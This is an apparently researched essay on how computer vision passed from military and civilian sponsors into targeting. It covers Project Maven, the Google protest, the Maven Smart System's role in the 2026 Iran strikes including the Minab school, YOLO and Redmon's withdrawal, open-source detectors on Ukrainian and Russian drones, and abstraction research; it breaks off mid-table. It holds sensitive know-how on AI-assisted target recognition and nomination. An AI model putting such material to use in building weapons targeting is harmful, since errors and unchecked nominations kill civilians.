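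DARPA's money helped keep the field going in the three years before the 2012 breakthrough, and it gave the agency the kind of direct contact with researchers that John Foster, then the Pentagon's head of research, had defended in 1969. But the programme did not produce AlexNet, which came from a Canadian group and learned from labelled images rather than the unlabelled data DARPA had hoped to use. Without DARPA, AlexNet would probably not have come much later.

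### What civilian sponsorship changed

Civilian sponsors got the same kind of recogniser as military ones. A convolutional network learns to separate whatever classes its training images contain, and the filters that distinguish breeds of dog are a good starting point for distinguishing types of vehicle. An ATR engineer could therefore take a network trained on ImageNet, replace its last layer and continue training it on military images. This takes far fewer images than training from scratch, which especially helps armed forces because they are always short of images.

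But control over the pace of research did shift, and so did the expertise. In the 1980s DARPA could set a vision laboratory's problems and deadlines. After 2012 the people with the most experience were at universities and, increasingly, at technology companies that made their money from advertising and consumer products. If the Pentagon wanted the best recognisers, it had to persuade those companies to work for it, and their employees could object.

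Military money paid for parts of the physiology, the learning method and the dictionary, but calling it decisive seems too strong. Each of those projects had other sponsors too or could have found them, and no military agency chose the combination that worked. Because of those contributions, though, the case cannot show what would have happened without any military money. It shows something narrower but more useful for steering research, which is that the result was no harder to use in weapons when most of the decisive work moved to sponsors with no interest in them. By solving the problem of position and the shortage of labelled images, those sponsors probably made target recognition better sooner than the Pentagon's own programmes would have.

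Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever formed a company, which Google bought in 2013. Four years later the Pentagon set up Project Maven to find objects in drone video and hired Google, among other companies.

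## Project Maven, 2017–2026

Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, thought the Pentagon was adopting AI too slowly. On 26 April 2017, in the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), he set up a small team to process drone video from the campaign against the Islamic State. The software was to detect and classify objects and alert analysts, and the team was to add it to existing systems in "90-day sprints". Work wanted the Pentagon to start using what universities and technology companies had achieved since 2012, and was not asking for new science.

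### More video than anyone could watch

Drones gave the Pentagon more video than its analysts could watch, a much larger version of the CIA's problem in the 1960s. Allen (2017), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, described drones that each recorded many terabytes a day, of which a team working around the clock could use only a fraction. After a roadside bomb went off in Iraq, analysts could rewind the video to see who had planted it. But most of their work was counting cars and people and typing the totals into a spreadsheet or a slide, and nobody ever looked at most of the data. Jack Shanahan, the Air Force general who directed Maven, said in a speech reported in Trajectory Magazine's *Acquiring Algorithmic Aptitude* (2017) that hiring 1,000 more analysts was neither realistic nor feasible.

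DARPA had already tried to automate this work. In 2008 it asked for proposals for VIRAT, the Video and Image Retrieval and Analysis Tool, which was to let an analyst search thousands of hours of drone video for an activity, such as a person digging or vehicles forming a convoy. It was also to send alerts during live missions, for example when someone entered a building. DARPA would not normally pay for research on detecting the objects themselves, because it thought existing detectors were good enough to build on. The neural networks of 2012 showed that there had been much room for improvement. VIRAT's researchers publicly released some of their test video in 2011, and academics used it as others had used the MSTAR radar images.

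Maven's first goal was simpler than VIRAT's. The software only had to find objects, and analysts would work out what people were doing with them.

### How the team built the recogniser

AI experts had advised the Pentagon to start with a narrow problem with plenty of data, where no lives were at stake and an occasional mistake would not be a disaster. Counting objects in drone video seemed to fit. None of the team's six founding members was an AI expert. According to Allen, the project cost about $70 million.

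Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Maven day to day, described the work in the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*. The team chose 38 classes of object that mattered in the fight against the Islamic State. Military analysts and engineers sorted and cleaned the footage, and a commercial company provided the labelling tools. The Pentagon bought graphics processors to train the networks and held a competition for companies to supply the algorithms.

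People labelled more than 150,000 images for the first training sets, or nearly 4,000 per class if the classes were equally common. The CIA's contractor had asked for several hundred images per class in 1966 and never got them. Shanahan's team wanted a million images by the end of January 2018, because a vehicle's appearance changes with the camera's height and angle and the image's sharpness. Starting from a network trained on ordinary photographs could reduce the number needed, but the network still had to be trained on drone video, in which a truck seen from above may be a few dozen pixels.

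The analysts tried unfinished versions and told the developers what was wrong. In early December 2017, just over six months after the money arrived, Maven's first algorithms were supporting real drone missions in the Middle East. Cukor hoped that one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work. He said that AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon".

Maven's speed depended on decades of work elsewhere. Cukor called the state of commercial computer vision "stunning" and credited researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon and MIT, as well as the $36 billion that industry had invested the previous year.

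### How accurate it was

Few accuracy figures for Maven are public. According to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), the Maven Smart System, the larger software platform that grew out of the project, correctly identified tanks 60% of the time in early tests, compared with 84% for human analysts. In snow, the software's rate fell to 30%.

The drop in snow fits the results of the radar tests in new scenes. The figures do not include a false-alarm rate, so they do not show how many of the software's alarms were worth an analyst's time. They also do not give the analysts' own result in snow.

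A weak recogniser can still help a person if it makes different mistakes. Of 100 tanks, the analysts would miss 16. If the software's misses were independent of theirs, it would find 60% of those 16, and about 6 would go undetected. The true number would be higher, because some tanks, such as those under trees, are hard for both to spot. The figures are also several years old, and the software has certainly improved since. In his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026), Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a House subcommittee that advanced AI is often more accurate than any analyst working alone, but he gave no measurements to support this.

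### The protest at Google

In March 2018, the technology site Gizmodo revealed that Google was working on Maven. As a subcontractor, Google supplied TensorFlow, its free machine learning software, and helped the Pentagon use it to recognise objects in unclassified images. The company said the software flagged images for people to review and was for "non-offensive uses only". According to emails Gizmodo later obtained, Google's share was $15 million over about 18 months, and its sales staff hoped the project would grow to as much as $250 million a year.

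In April more than 3,000 employees signed a letter to chief executive Sundar Pichai that began: "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." They asked him to cancel the contract and to publish a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. Google's managers had assured them that the software would not fly drones or launch weapons. The signers answered that the military, once it had the technology, could easily use it to help with those tasks.

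About a dozen employees resigned. On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. A week later Pichai published a set of AI Principles. Google promised not to develop AI for weapons, for other technologies whose main purpose was to cause or directly facilitate injury to people, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Pichai added that Google would keep working with governments and the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity and search and rescue.

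The pledge was narrower than what the employees had asked for. Google could have argued that injuring people was not the main purpose of software for counting cars, so the pledge might have allowed Maven in its original form. Google left the project by deciding not to renew the contract. In December 2022, while the pledge was still in force, the Pentagon chose Google as one of four companies to share cloud computing contracts worth up to $9 billion.

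On 4 February 2025 Google removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance. Demis Hassabis, who leads its AI research, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments sharing their values should work together on AI that supports national security. The pledge had lasted less than seven years, and nobody outside Google could have enforced it. Some employees had kept protesting against military work, campaigning from 2021 as No Tech for Apartheid against Project Nimbus, a contract to supply cloud computing to Israel's government and military. In April 2024 Google dismissed about 50 people over the protests.

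### Who took over

The Pentagon's main contractor stayed on, Microsoft and Amazon received subcontracts, and the drone maker Anduril joined the project. The most important newcomer was Palantir, a data analysis company whose early investors included the CIA's venture capital fund. Palantir built the Maven Smart System, which combines the results of image recognition with other intelligence on one screen.

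Google's departure may have delayed the project by some months, but it did not stop it for long. In October 2019, about seven months after Google's contract ran out, American forces used the Maven Smart System in the operation that killed the Islamic State's leader, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, according to a book by the journalist Katrina Manson that Just Security summarises. The employees had kept their own company out of one military project, which was part of what they wanted. But they could not stop other companies from doing the same work with published methods, and it went to firms whose executives were openly enthusiastic about it.

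In 2023 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency took over Maven's image recognition. The agency's predecessor had absorbed the CIA's old photo-interpretation centre in 1996, so the work had returned to the organisation that first asked for it. Stanley told Congress that by May 2026 the Pentagon was turning the Maven Smart System into a department-wide "program of record", its term for a programme with a lasting place in the budget.

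In 2024 the Army awarded Palantir a five-year, $480 million contract for the system, and a year later it raised the limit by $795 million. Developments Today's *A Strike That Changed the Debate* gives the total as $1.3 billion, roughly 18 times what Maven cost at the start. Stanley counted more than 50,000 users, including front-line operators, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the president. He wants to extend such tools to the department's more than three million people.

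### From recognising objects to nominating targets

Stanley says the system grew because good recognition was not enough. Analysts were still copying results between eight screens and into PowerPoint, so Palantir's software took on the steps after recognition. In a promotional video reported by KTVZ, a television station in Oregon, Stanley showed how a user moves a detected object into a "workflow" for military leaders to consider. Staff had previously moved detections by hand through eight or nine separate systems.

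Albergotti (2026) describes the rest of the process in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. The system takes in satellite images, radar, reports from human sources and language-model summaries of documents. It can suggest targets, help rank them, and work out which munitions and how much fuel an attack would need. A person then approves or rejects the plan.

Recognising an object and nominating a target are different tasks, and they go wrong in different ways. If a system detects a truck in an image, a second analyst can check the detection by looking. Whether to nominate the truck as a target depends on whose it is, who is near it, whether the law allows an attack, and whether it is worth a missile. The image shows little of this, so the answers come from records and intelligence reports, some of them years old. A nomination is only as reliable as those sources,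 and a detection rate, whether 60% or 99%, does not measure their reliability.

David Deptula, a retired general who planned the air attacks of the 1991 Gulf War, told Task & Purpose, a military news site, that the critical distinction is between AI supporting the "kill chain" and AI controlling it. The Maven Smart System only supports it by that test, because a person decides, but software that suggests and ranks targets influences which of several thousand places a commander considers. Irwin argued about wartime aircraft recognition that whoever draws up the list of targets has already made part of the decision. That argument applies far better here than it did to the perceptron.

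The Army said that it had identified 55 targets a day with AI systems on a recent deployment, and that better tools could raise this to 5,000, according to Slashdot's *US Army Says It Could Acquire Targets Faster With 'Advanced AI'*, which draws on a Government Accountability Office report.

### The campaign against Iran

American forces had used Maven in combat well before 2026. The Pentagon credits it with helping to choose targets for air strikes in Iraq, Syria and Yemen in 2024, and with finding hostile vessels in the Red Sea, according to the encyclopaedia entry *Project Maven*. When later asked whether AI had played a part in strikes that killed civilians in Iraq that year, the Pentagon said it could not determine this, Tech Policy Press reported. If that is true, the military was not keeping the records an investigator would need.

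On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that American officials said they relied on the Maven Smart System to identify the most important targets and help choose the weapons. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) cited five people who said that the Israeli military was using it too. According to Just Security, the United States selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as it could have processed before Maven. By 11 March American forces had hit 5,500 targets, and in May Stanley put the number at more than 13,000.

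The table shows the average time per target, calculated from some of these numbers. The Army's figures are for targets that staff identified, while the figure for 28 February to 11 March is for targets that American forces hit.

| | Targets | Per day | Average interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army deployment, with AI | – | 55 | 26 minutes |
| Iran, 28 February to 11 March | 5,500 | about 460 | about 3 minutes |
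| Iran, first 24 hours | 1,000 | 1,000 | 86 seconds |
| Army's hope for the future | – | 5,000 | 17 seconds |

Many people work in parallel, and staff had prepared many of the targets years earlier, so these intervals do not mean that anyone approved a strike in 86 seconds. If a careful check takes ten minutes, 1,000 targets need 167 hours of checking, and seven people working around the clock could finish that in a day. Checking 5,000 targets a day would take 35 people. The military can supply that many reviewers. It matters more whether they look at anything beyond what the system shows them.

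Stanley told Congress that Maven and a related data platform had compressed targeting timelines "from days into seconds". In the same statement he made a much more modest claim about a different part of the process, that the time needed to synchronise targeting in the region had fallen from weeks to hours. In a video quoted by the news aggregator Newswav, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, said that AI tools helped his staff sift data in seconds and that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot".

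### What is known about the school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Teachers had heard that Tehran was under attack and were telephoning parents to collect their children. Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) puts the death toll at between 157 and 168, and reports that the research group Airwars has identified 157 of the dead, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. A United Nations mission also counted 157 dead. It concluded that an American air strike had hit the school with two cruise missiles, and that there were reasonable grounds to believe this was a war crime.

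The building had once been part of a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. A wall separating it from the base appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, cited by Air Force Times. The school had its own website and was active on social media.

The American military's preliminary inquiry found that the United States had carried out the strike by mistake. One official told The Intercept (2026) that Central Command, which ran the campaign, had attacked using long-outdated coordinates from another defence agency. An official told the Associated Press that one analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before the strike, but the information had not reached the people who prepared the targets. President Trump said in June that he had seen nothing to make him think the United States was responsible.

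Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, had also cut the staff of the Pentagon's centre for protecting civilians, whose job was to prevent such mistakes. Wes Bryant, who had worked there, told the Associated Press that the cuts stopped the centre from updating the list of schools, hospitals and other places that forces must not attack. He said people at the Pentagon already knew that the list was out of date.

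### The dispute over AI's part

In March, officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error (*U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, reprinted in the Oman Observer). Albergotti made the fullest case for this view a week later. The former military officials and others he interviewed said the compound was a fixed target that would have been on a list compiled over decades. Maven's AI was mostly meant for unknown or moving targets. People had failed to notice the new wall and entrance, and had missed public information that an internet search would have found. Albergotti argued that AI would have been less likely than people to make this mistake.

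By October there was a different account. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation that cited people involved in the military's internal review. They said that records still labelled the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, that the Maven Smart System had included it among its recommended targets for the first day, and that some Central Command staff had trusted the system's recommendations too much. Maven had cut work on the list of proposed targets from hours to minutes, and no specialist in civilian harm had assessed the site. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack.

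Both accounts trace the original mistake to an old record that people had failed to correct. They differ over whether Maven then put the site forward and whether this made anyone less careful. Bloomberg's sources were closer to the review than Albergotti's, so their account deserves more weight on what the software did. But they were anonymous, and by late October the Pentagon had still not published its findings, which Central Command had received in April, according to KEYT, a Californian television station. Some reports go further than the evidence allows. Developments Today, for example, states as fact that Maven "generated" the target.

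Bloomberg's account doesn't show that the school would have survived without Maven. The site was recorded as a military facility, and planners working by hand might also have chosen it. But they would probably have chosen fewer targets for the first day and had more time for each. Just Security mentions reports that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence. If those reports are accurate, someone had noticed the problem, but the process continued.

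No published account blames image recognition or suggests that a network labelled the school a barracks. Albergotti's sources described a check that might have saved the children. Reviewers who notice something odd can request a computer vision comparison of old and new satellite images. It is unclear whether anyone requested one at Minab. RADIUS, a project that DARPA and the CIA ran in the early 1990s, was meant to find changes at known sites by comparing images. The wall had been visible from space for at least nine years.

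David Petraeus, a retired general and former CIA director, said on 23 October that AI had helped with the targeting but that he believed a person made the final decision. That is probably right, but it doesn't fully answer what more than 120 House Democrats had asked Hegseth in March, because a person can approve a target without verifying it. Common Dreams quotes their letter, which asked whether anyone had used the Maven Smart System to identify the school as a target and, if so, whether "a human [did] verify the accuracy of this target".

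### What witnesses told Congress

On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the House of Representatives that can hold hearings but not write laws, took up the subject. Its *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses, none of them from the Pentagon or Palantir. They came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the Institute for Innovative Governance and an ethics centre at the University of Massachusetts Boston.

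In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) reports the witnesses' main warning, that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions AI has helped make. This directly challenges Cooper's assurance. If the software proposes targets faster than people can check them, people still formally make the final decision, but they may be relying on the same outdated record as the software.

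Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for United Nations talks in June, covers the same stage of the process. It describes armed forces bringing AI into decisions about whom to target, how much force to use and how to weigh expected harm to civilians. A more accurate object detector would not address those concerns, just as it would not have corrected the record on Minab.

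Some lawmakers have begun to write rules for this stage. The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2027 would direct the Pentagon to extend its rules on autonomous weapons to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. In the Senate, Elissa Slotkin has proposed requiring AI systems used in applying force to make no more errors than trained human operators. The tank recogniser in Maven's early tests would have failed that standard. To apply the standard to target nominations, the Pentagon would have to decide what counts as an error and record which targets the software proposed.

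## YOLO and the open-source object detectors

Maven had about $70 million and a team of people to label its images. By then, anyone with a good graphics card could download an object detector for free. The best known was YOLO, short for "You Only Look Once", which Joseph Redmon, a graduate student at the University of Washington, developed with three colleagues. *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015) suggested using it in self-driving cars, robots and devices that describe a scene to their users.

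### Finding every object in one pass

An image classifier such as AlexNet labels a whole picture, while a detector must also locate each object in it. Earlier detectors did this by running a classifier many times per image. R-CNN, a leading method, picked out about 2,000 regions that might contain an object, classified each one and removed duplicates. This took more than 40 seconds per image.

YOLO runs one convolutional network once per image. It divides the image into a grid of 7 by 7 cells, and the cell that contains an object's centre is responsible for detecting that object. For each cell, the network predicts two boxes, using five numbers per box, with two for position, two for size and one for confidence. It also predicts a probability for each of the 20 object classes in the test. The network therefore outputs 30 numbers per cell, or 1,470 for the whole image, all at once.

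The researchers trained the confidence number to combine two things, the chance that the box contains an object and how well the box fits it. They measured fit by intersection over union (IOU), the area that the predicted box shares with the correct one, divided by the total area the two cover. The score for a class is then

P(class, given an object) × P(object) × IOU.

If a box has a confidence of 0.8 and the probability of "car" in its cell is 0.9, the box's score for "car" is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The program reports the box if the score exceeds a threshold. As in any other recogniser, a higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more missed targets.

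IOU also shows why small objects are hard to detect. If a predicted box 40 points square is 4 points too far to the left, its IOU is still 0.82. The same error gives a box 8 points square an IOU of 0.33, and the test counted anything below 0.5 as a miss. YOLO placed boxes less precisely than its rivals. It also struggled with groups of small objects, such as flocks of birds, because each cell could report only two boxes, both of the same class.

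The table compares detectors on the same set of photographs. Accuracy is mean average precision, a score out of 100 that is high when a detector finds most of the objects and raises few false alarms. The last column gives the distance a vehicle at 60 kilometres an hour travels between processed images.

| Detector | Accuracy | Images per second | Distance travelled between images |
|---|---|---|---|
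| Fast R-CNN | 70.0 | 0.5 | 33 m |
| Faster R-CNN | 73.2 | 7 | 2.4 m |
| YOLO | 63.4 | 45 | 0.4 m |
| Fast YOLO | 52.7 | 155 | 0.1 m |

YOLO gave up some accuracy for enough speed to follow moving objects in live video. The researchers ran it on a high-end graphics card, but a network that runs faster than it needs to on a desktop computer can be cut down to run on a much weaker one. This matters on a small drone, which has little power and may lose its radio link to any larger computer.

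YOLO had two other strengths that ATR engineers had long wanted. Only about 5% of its most confident detections were empty background, compared with 13.6% for Fast R-CNN, though targets were common in the test photographs. YOLO also coped better with unfamiliar images. When researchers trained detectors on photographs and tested them on Picasso's paintings, YOLO's score for finding people fell from 59 to 53, while R-CNN's fell from 54 to 10.

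### Redmon's withdrawal

The Office of Naval Research (ONR), which had funded the perceptron, also helped fund YOLO, along with the National Science Foundation and a private award named after Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen. *YOLO9000* (2016) introduced the second version of YOLO. It used WordNet, the dictionary behind ImageNet's categories, to merge two image collections so that the model could detect more than 9,000 kinds of object.

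Redmon and Farhadi (2018) released the third version, *YOLOv3*, in April 2018, the month Google employees wrote their letter against Maven. The paper is full of jokes, but it ends with a serious question: "What are we going to do with these detectors now that we have them?" Redmon hoped that most people would use them for things like counting zebras in a national park. He pointed out sarcastically that the main funders of vision research were companies that harvest personal data and armed forces that kill people with new technology. A footnote disclosed that ONR and Google were funding him. He told researchers to consider the harm their work might do and look for ways to reduce it, but he did not tell them to stop.

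On 20 February 2020 Redmon announced on Twitter that he had stopped doing computer vision research. He wrote that he had loved the work, but that its military applications and the privacy concerns "eventually became impossible to ignore".

Synced's *YOLO Creator Joseph Redmon Stopped CV Research Due to Ethical Concerns* (2020) describes the argument that prompted Redmon's announcement. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had begun asking authors to discuss the social consequences of their work. Roger Grosse, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, asked for an example of a paper that someone should not submit for such reasons, and Redmon offered his own experience. Grosse thought predicting consequences was a job for specialists. Redmon replied that researchers could not leave the question to others just because it was hard. A Stanford student thought Redmon could have done more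 good by staying and using his reputation to raise awareness, and others suggested that he work only on medical images.

The last suggestion would have avoided direct military work, but improving a tumour detector may also improve the detection of trucks. Redmon based his own refusal on the belief that nobody would develop facial recognition if enough researchers thought about its risks. His departure could not test that belief, because hardly anyone followed him.

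### New versions without him

Within months, Alexey Bochkovskiy, Chien-Yao Wang and Hong-Yuan Mark Liao released a fourth version. By June, Clark (2020) was reporting another, and a quarrel over the name, in the newsletter *Import AI 201*. Redmon's three versions had come out about a year and a half apart. *YOLOv1 to YOLOv10* (2024), a review from August 2024, covers seven more numbered versions since his withdrawal, about one every eight months. Several groups produced them independently, so a higher number doesn't always mean an improvement on the one before. The faster pace probably owes more to the field's growth than to his absence, which evidently did not slow development.

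According to the same review, YOLOv3 was still the most popular version six years after its release. Redmon had stopped working on YOLO, but he had in effect put his code in the public domain, so he could not stop anyone from using it for any purpose. Ultralytics, which makes some of the most widely used later versions, uses a stricter licence, the AGPL. Anyone who distributes a modified version, or offers one as an online service, must publish its source code unless they buy a commercial licence. The AGPL still allows any use, including in weapons.

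Most uses of YOLO are unrelated to war. *A Study on Real-time Object Detection using Deep Learning* (2026) cites a paper that used the sixth version to watch for dangerous crowding among cage-free hens. Ukrainian researchers have trained the eleventh version to spot explosive ordnance in drone images, which could help to clear it.

### Open detectors in Ukraine

In the war in Ukraine, jamming often cuts the link between a drone and its pilot, which gives both sides reason to put recognition software on the drone. Both armies also lose drones so quickly that expensive software makes little sense. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, found that Ukrainian engineers increasingly built on open-source vision models to save time and money. One company's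 guidance module, with a camera and a small computer, cost $50 to $100.

With open-source detectors, a teenager can now start work on target recognition without a sponsor. Root Nation's *How 19-Year-Old Ukrainian Is Developing Computer Vision System for FPV Drones* describes a young developer who spent two weeks labelling images and then gave himself 48 hours to train two models with Ultralytics' YOLO. The CIA's contractor had spent years on a similar task in the 1960s. Training a model is still a long way from having one that works in combat.

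Russian developers also adapt open models, including YOLO, for military use, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence published details of the V2U, a Russian drone that can reportedly find and choose its own targets. Hubina (2025), in *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*, reports that it carried a Chinese minicomputer built around a module from the American company Nvidia. In August 2026 Ukrainian investigators found the same type of module in the wreckage of another Russian drone, which they said had selected its own target and killed three people. The drone's object-recognition software was unencrypted and still readable, according to Katola (2026) in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*.

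Ukraine ordered 10,000 drones with AI guidance in 2024, about half a percent of the nearly two million it bought. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* still described AI on both sides' drones as limited. By October 2026 President Volodymyr Zelenskyy was warning that AI could lead battlefield decisions as early as the following year (Kakissis, 2026, *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*).

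Outsiders find it hard to tell how many drones recognise their targets, because software can follow a marked object without identifying it. EDR Magazine's *Combat use of AI in Ukraine* notes that more strike videos have shown a box around the target since early 2024, and infers the use of AI from the box. But in one system that CSIS saw demonstrated, the box appeared only after the pilot had picked out a truck and flipped a switch. The software then followed the truck and steered the drone.

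The same confusion affects the most quoted figures on reliability. CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%, so that one or two drones could do the work of eight or nine. These figures describe the final approach to a target that a person has usually chosen, and don't measure detection or false alarms.

CSIS's evidence on recognition is mostly descriptive. The software does well in controlled conditions and worse in war, where both armies put out inflatable tanks and fake guns, hide vehicles under nets, and fight in fog, snow and ruined towns. Engineers have to keep retraining it as the enemy changes its methods. Ukraine's defence ministry keeps a separate set of test images, including tanks in bushes and under anti-drone nets. This set is a much better test than the one most researchers used for radar images. One Ukrainian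 company's software recognises infantry, tanks and civilian cars, among other things.

### Licences that forbid weapons

A developer who objects to military use can still publish, under a licence that bans it. Such a licence does not count as open source under the usual definition, which requires that anyone can use the software for any purpose. Some AI developers have used one anyway. Meta's terms for its Llama language models ban military uses, though in November 2024 the company made an exception for American defence agencies and their contractors.

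No court appears to have enforced a licence's ban on weapons use. There is a legal basis for doing so, at least in the United States, where an appeals court ruled in 2008, in a case about model-train software, that breaking the conditions of an open-source licence can infringe copyright. But the copyright owner would first have to discover the use, which armed forces normally keep secret. If the user were the American government, the owner could claim compensation but not stop the use. A Russian drone maker would face even less legal risk.

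Llama shows how hard it is to restrict military use through a licence. Bondar (2026) lists it among the Western models on which Russia builds military applications, despite Meta's terms. The same report finds that Russia's drones still depend on Western chips, despite sanctions and export controls. Governments enforce those controls with customs officers and criminal penalties, and chips have to be physically shipped. A licence on a file that anyone can copy is much harder to enforce. It probably influences companies and universities that obey the law and fear being sued, but most of them can choose another detector.

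### From papers to surveillance patents

Redmon had worried about privacy as well as war, and later research suggests he had reason to. In 2025, Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, Abeba Birhane and colleagues published a study in *Nature* of more than 19,000 papers given at one long-running computer vision conference between 1990 and 2020, and more than 23,000 patents that cite such papers. They read 100 papers and 100 patents by hand. According to Nature Asia, 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents extracted data about people. The number of papers cited in surveillance patents rose more than fivefold from the 1990s to the 2010s.

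A sample of 100 is small, but chance alone would be unlikely to move the first figure outside a range of 82% to 95%. The definition matters more than the sample size, because extracting data about people includes much besides surveillance. YOLO's test on Picasso's paintings would presumably count. The fivefold rise is more relevant, though some of it must reflect the growth of the field. A citation also doesn't prove that an invention depended on the paper, because applicants and patent examiners cite related work for legal reasons. The researchers had stronger evidence about language. They found that many papers call people "objects", and Myra Cheng, one of the team, said in 404 Media's *How the Surveillance AI Pipeline Literally Objectifies Human Beings* that this made it easier to ignore what the work might do to them.

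Garcia and Katirai (2026), in *The Weaponization of Computer Vision*, listed 469 companies and research institutes that sponsored the three main computer vision conferences between 2004 and 2024, and found that 44% had documented ties to military or surveillance work. About 30% of the sponsors with ties did not disclose them publicly. The 44% includes large companies for which such work is a sideline, and it does not distinguish ties to armies from ties to police forces or makers of security cameras. Garcia and Katirai argue that sponsors are well placed to shape the field. Sponsorship at one of the conferences in 2020 cost between £5,000 and £17,500, enough for a stand to recruit graduates but probably too little to change what anyone studies.

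## Research on abstraction and general reasoning, and its military use

YOLO and the other detectors find only the classes of object they were trained on, and the training requires many labeled examples. People can often learn a new class from a handful of examples, and since the 1960s a few researchers have studied how they do it. These researchers study abstraction, which means seeing what different things have in common and applying it to an unfamiliar case. Civilian sponsors paid for most of this work, and there is no sign that any of it became a military system. The armed forces instead got general reasoning from the large language models that companies had built to sell to everyone.

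### Bongard's puzzles

Mikhail Bongard, a Soviet computer scientist at the Academy of Sciences in Moscow, published a book on pattern recognition in 1967 and ended it with a hundred visual puzzles. Each puzzle has six drawings on the left and six on the right. The solver has to find a rule that fits every drawing on the left and none on the right.

In one of the easier puzzles, the drawings on the left are triangles and those on the right are four-sided figures. A solver might try size first, but size does not separate the two sides. Position and slant also fail. Counting corners works, because the triangles have three and the other figures have four. Most people solve it in seconds.

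It is harder for a program, because twelve drawings are so few. Suppose that a property has nothing to do with the answer, and that each drawing has an even chance of having it. The chance that all six drawings on one side have it and all six on the other lack it is

2 × (1/2)¹² = 1/2,048.

A program that measured 100,000 such properties would find about 49 that separate the two sides perfectly by accident, and the drawings would give it no reason to prefer "three corners" to any of them. A network that told tanks from trees by the weather would likewise have relied on a property that separated its examples by accident. People seem to share a sense of which properties are worth trying, and the puzzles test that sense.

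The Soviet state paid for Bongard's work through the Academy. His group put its recognition programs to practical use, but in geology, where they helped to tell oil-bearing rock layers from water-bearing ones.

### Copycat

Douglas Hofstadter, an American cognitive scientist, made the puzzles known in the West in his book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). He thought making analogies was central to thinking. In the 1980s he and his doctoral student Melanie Mitchell developed Copycat, a program that solves analogies between strings of letters.

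If *abc* changes to *abd*, how should *ijk* change? Most people answer *ijl*, because they read the change as "replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet". With *iijjkk*, the same rule taken literally gives *iijjkl*, but many people prefer *iijjll* because they treat each pair as one letter. Hofstadter wanted to know how a mind adapts a rule like this, and why it makes some changes more readily than others.

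Copycat had a small network of concepts, such as "first", "last", "successor" and "opposite". When the program found an example of a concept in the letters, that concept became more active and easier to exchange for a related one. The program had many small procedures for describing the letters, and it chose which to run at random but favoured those that looked promising. A number called the temperature measured how poorly the parts of the current description fitted together. While the temperature was high, the program chose almost at random, and as it fell, the program settled on one description.

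The hardest case was *xyz*, because nothing follows *z*. Copycat usually replaced the last letter with *d* and answered *xyd*. In some runs it detected that *abc* begins with the first letter of the alphabet and *xyz* ends with the last. It then swapped concepts for their opposites, changing "replace the last letter with its successor" to "replace the first letter with its predecessor", and answered *wyz*. Most people prefer this answer once they see it.

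The National Science Foundation, the universities of Michigan and Indiana, and donors from the computer industry, including Apple, supported the project. Some military money was also involved, since Hofstadter's first report on Copycat came out in 1984 as a memo of MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, which depended heavily on DARPA. But the program worked only with the alphabet. To use it, a defence contractor would have had to write a new network of concepts by hand for each subject. DARPA's ACRONYM had the same problem, because its aircraft models were also made by hand.

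### ARC

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) in 2019. He argued that a high score on a familiar task is weak evidence of intelligence, because enough training data can produce skill at almost anything. Each ARC task therefore has a new rule for the solver to discover. A task has a few pairs of small coloured grids, each pair showing an input and its output. The solver then gets one more input and has to produce its output with every cell correct.

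One of the public ARC tasks shows green lines on a black background. In the output, the black cells enclosed by the green lines have turned yellow, and nothing else has changed. Whether a cell is enclosed depends on the whole loop, because a black cell next to a green line may lie inside or outside it. One method that works is to mark every black cell that can be reached from the edge of the grid by moving up, down or sideways without crossing green, then colour the remaining black cells yellow. Minsky and Papert had proved that properties of this kind were hard for a perceptron, but the main difficulty in ARC is finding the rule from two or three examples.

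| Version | Released | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
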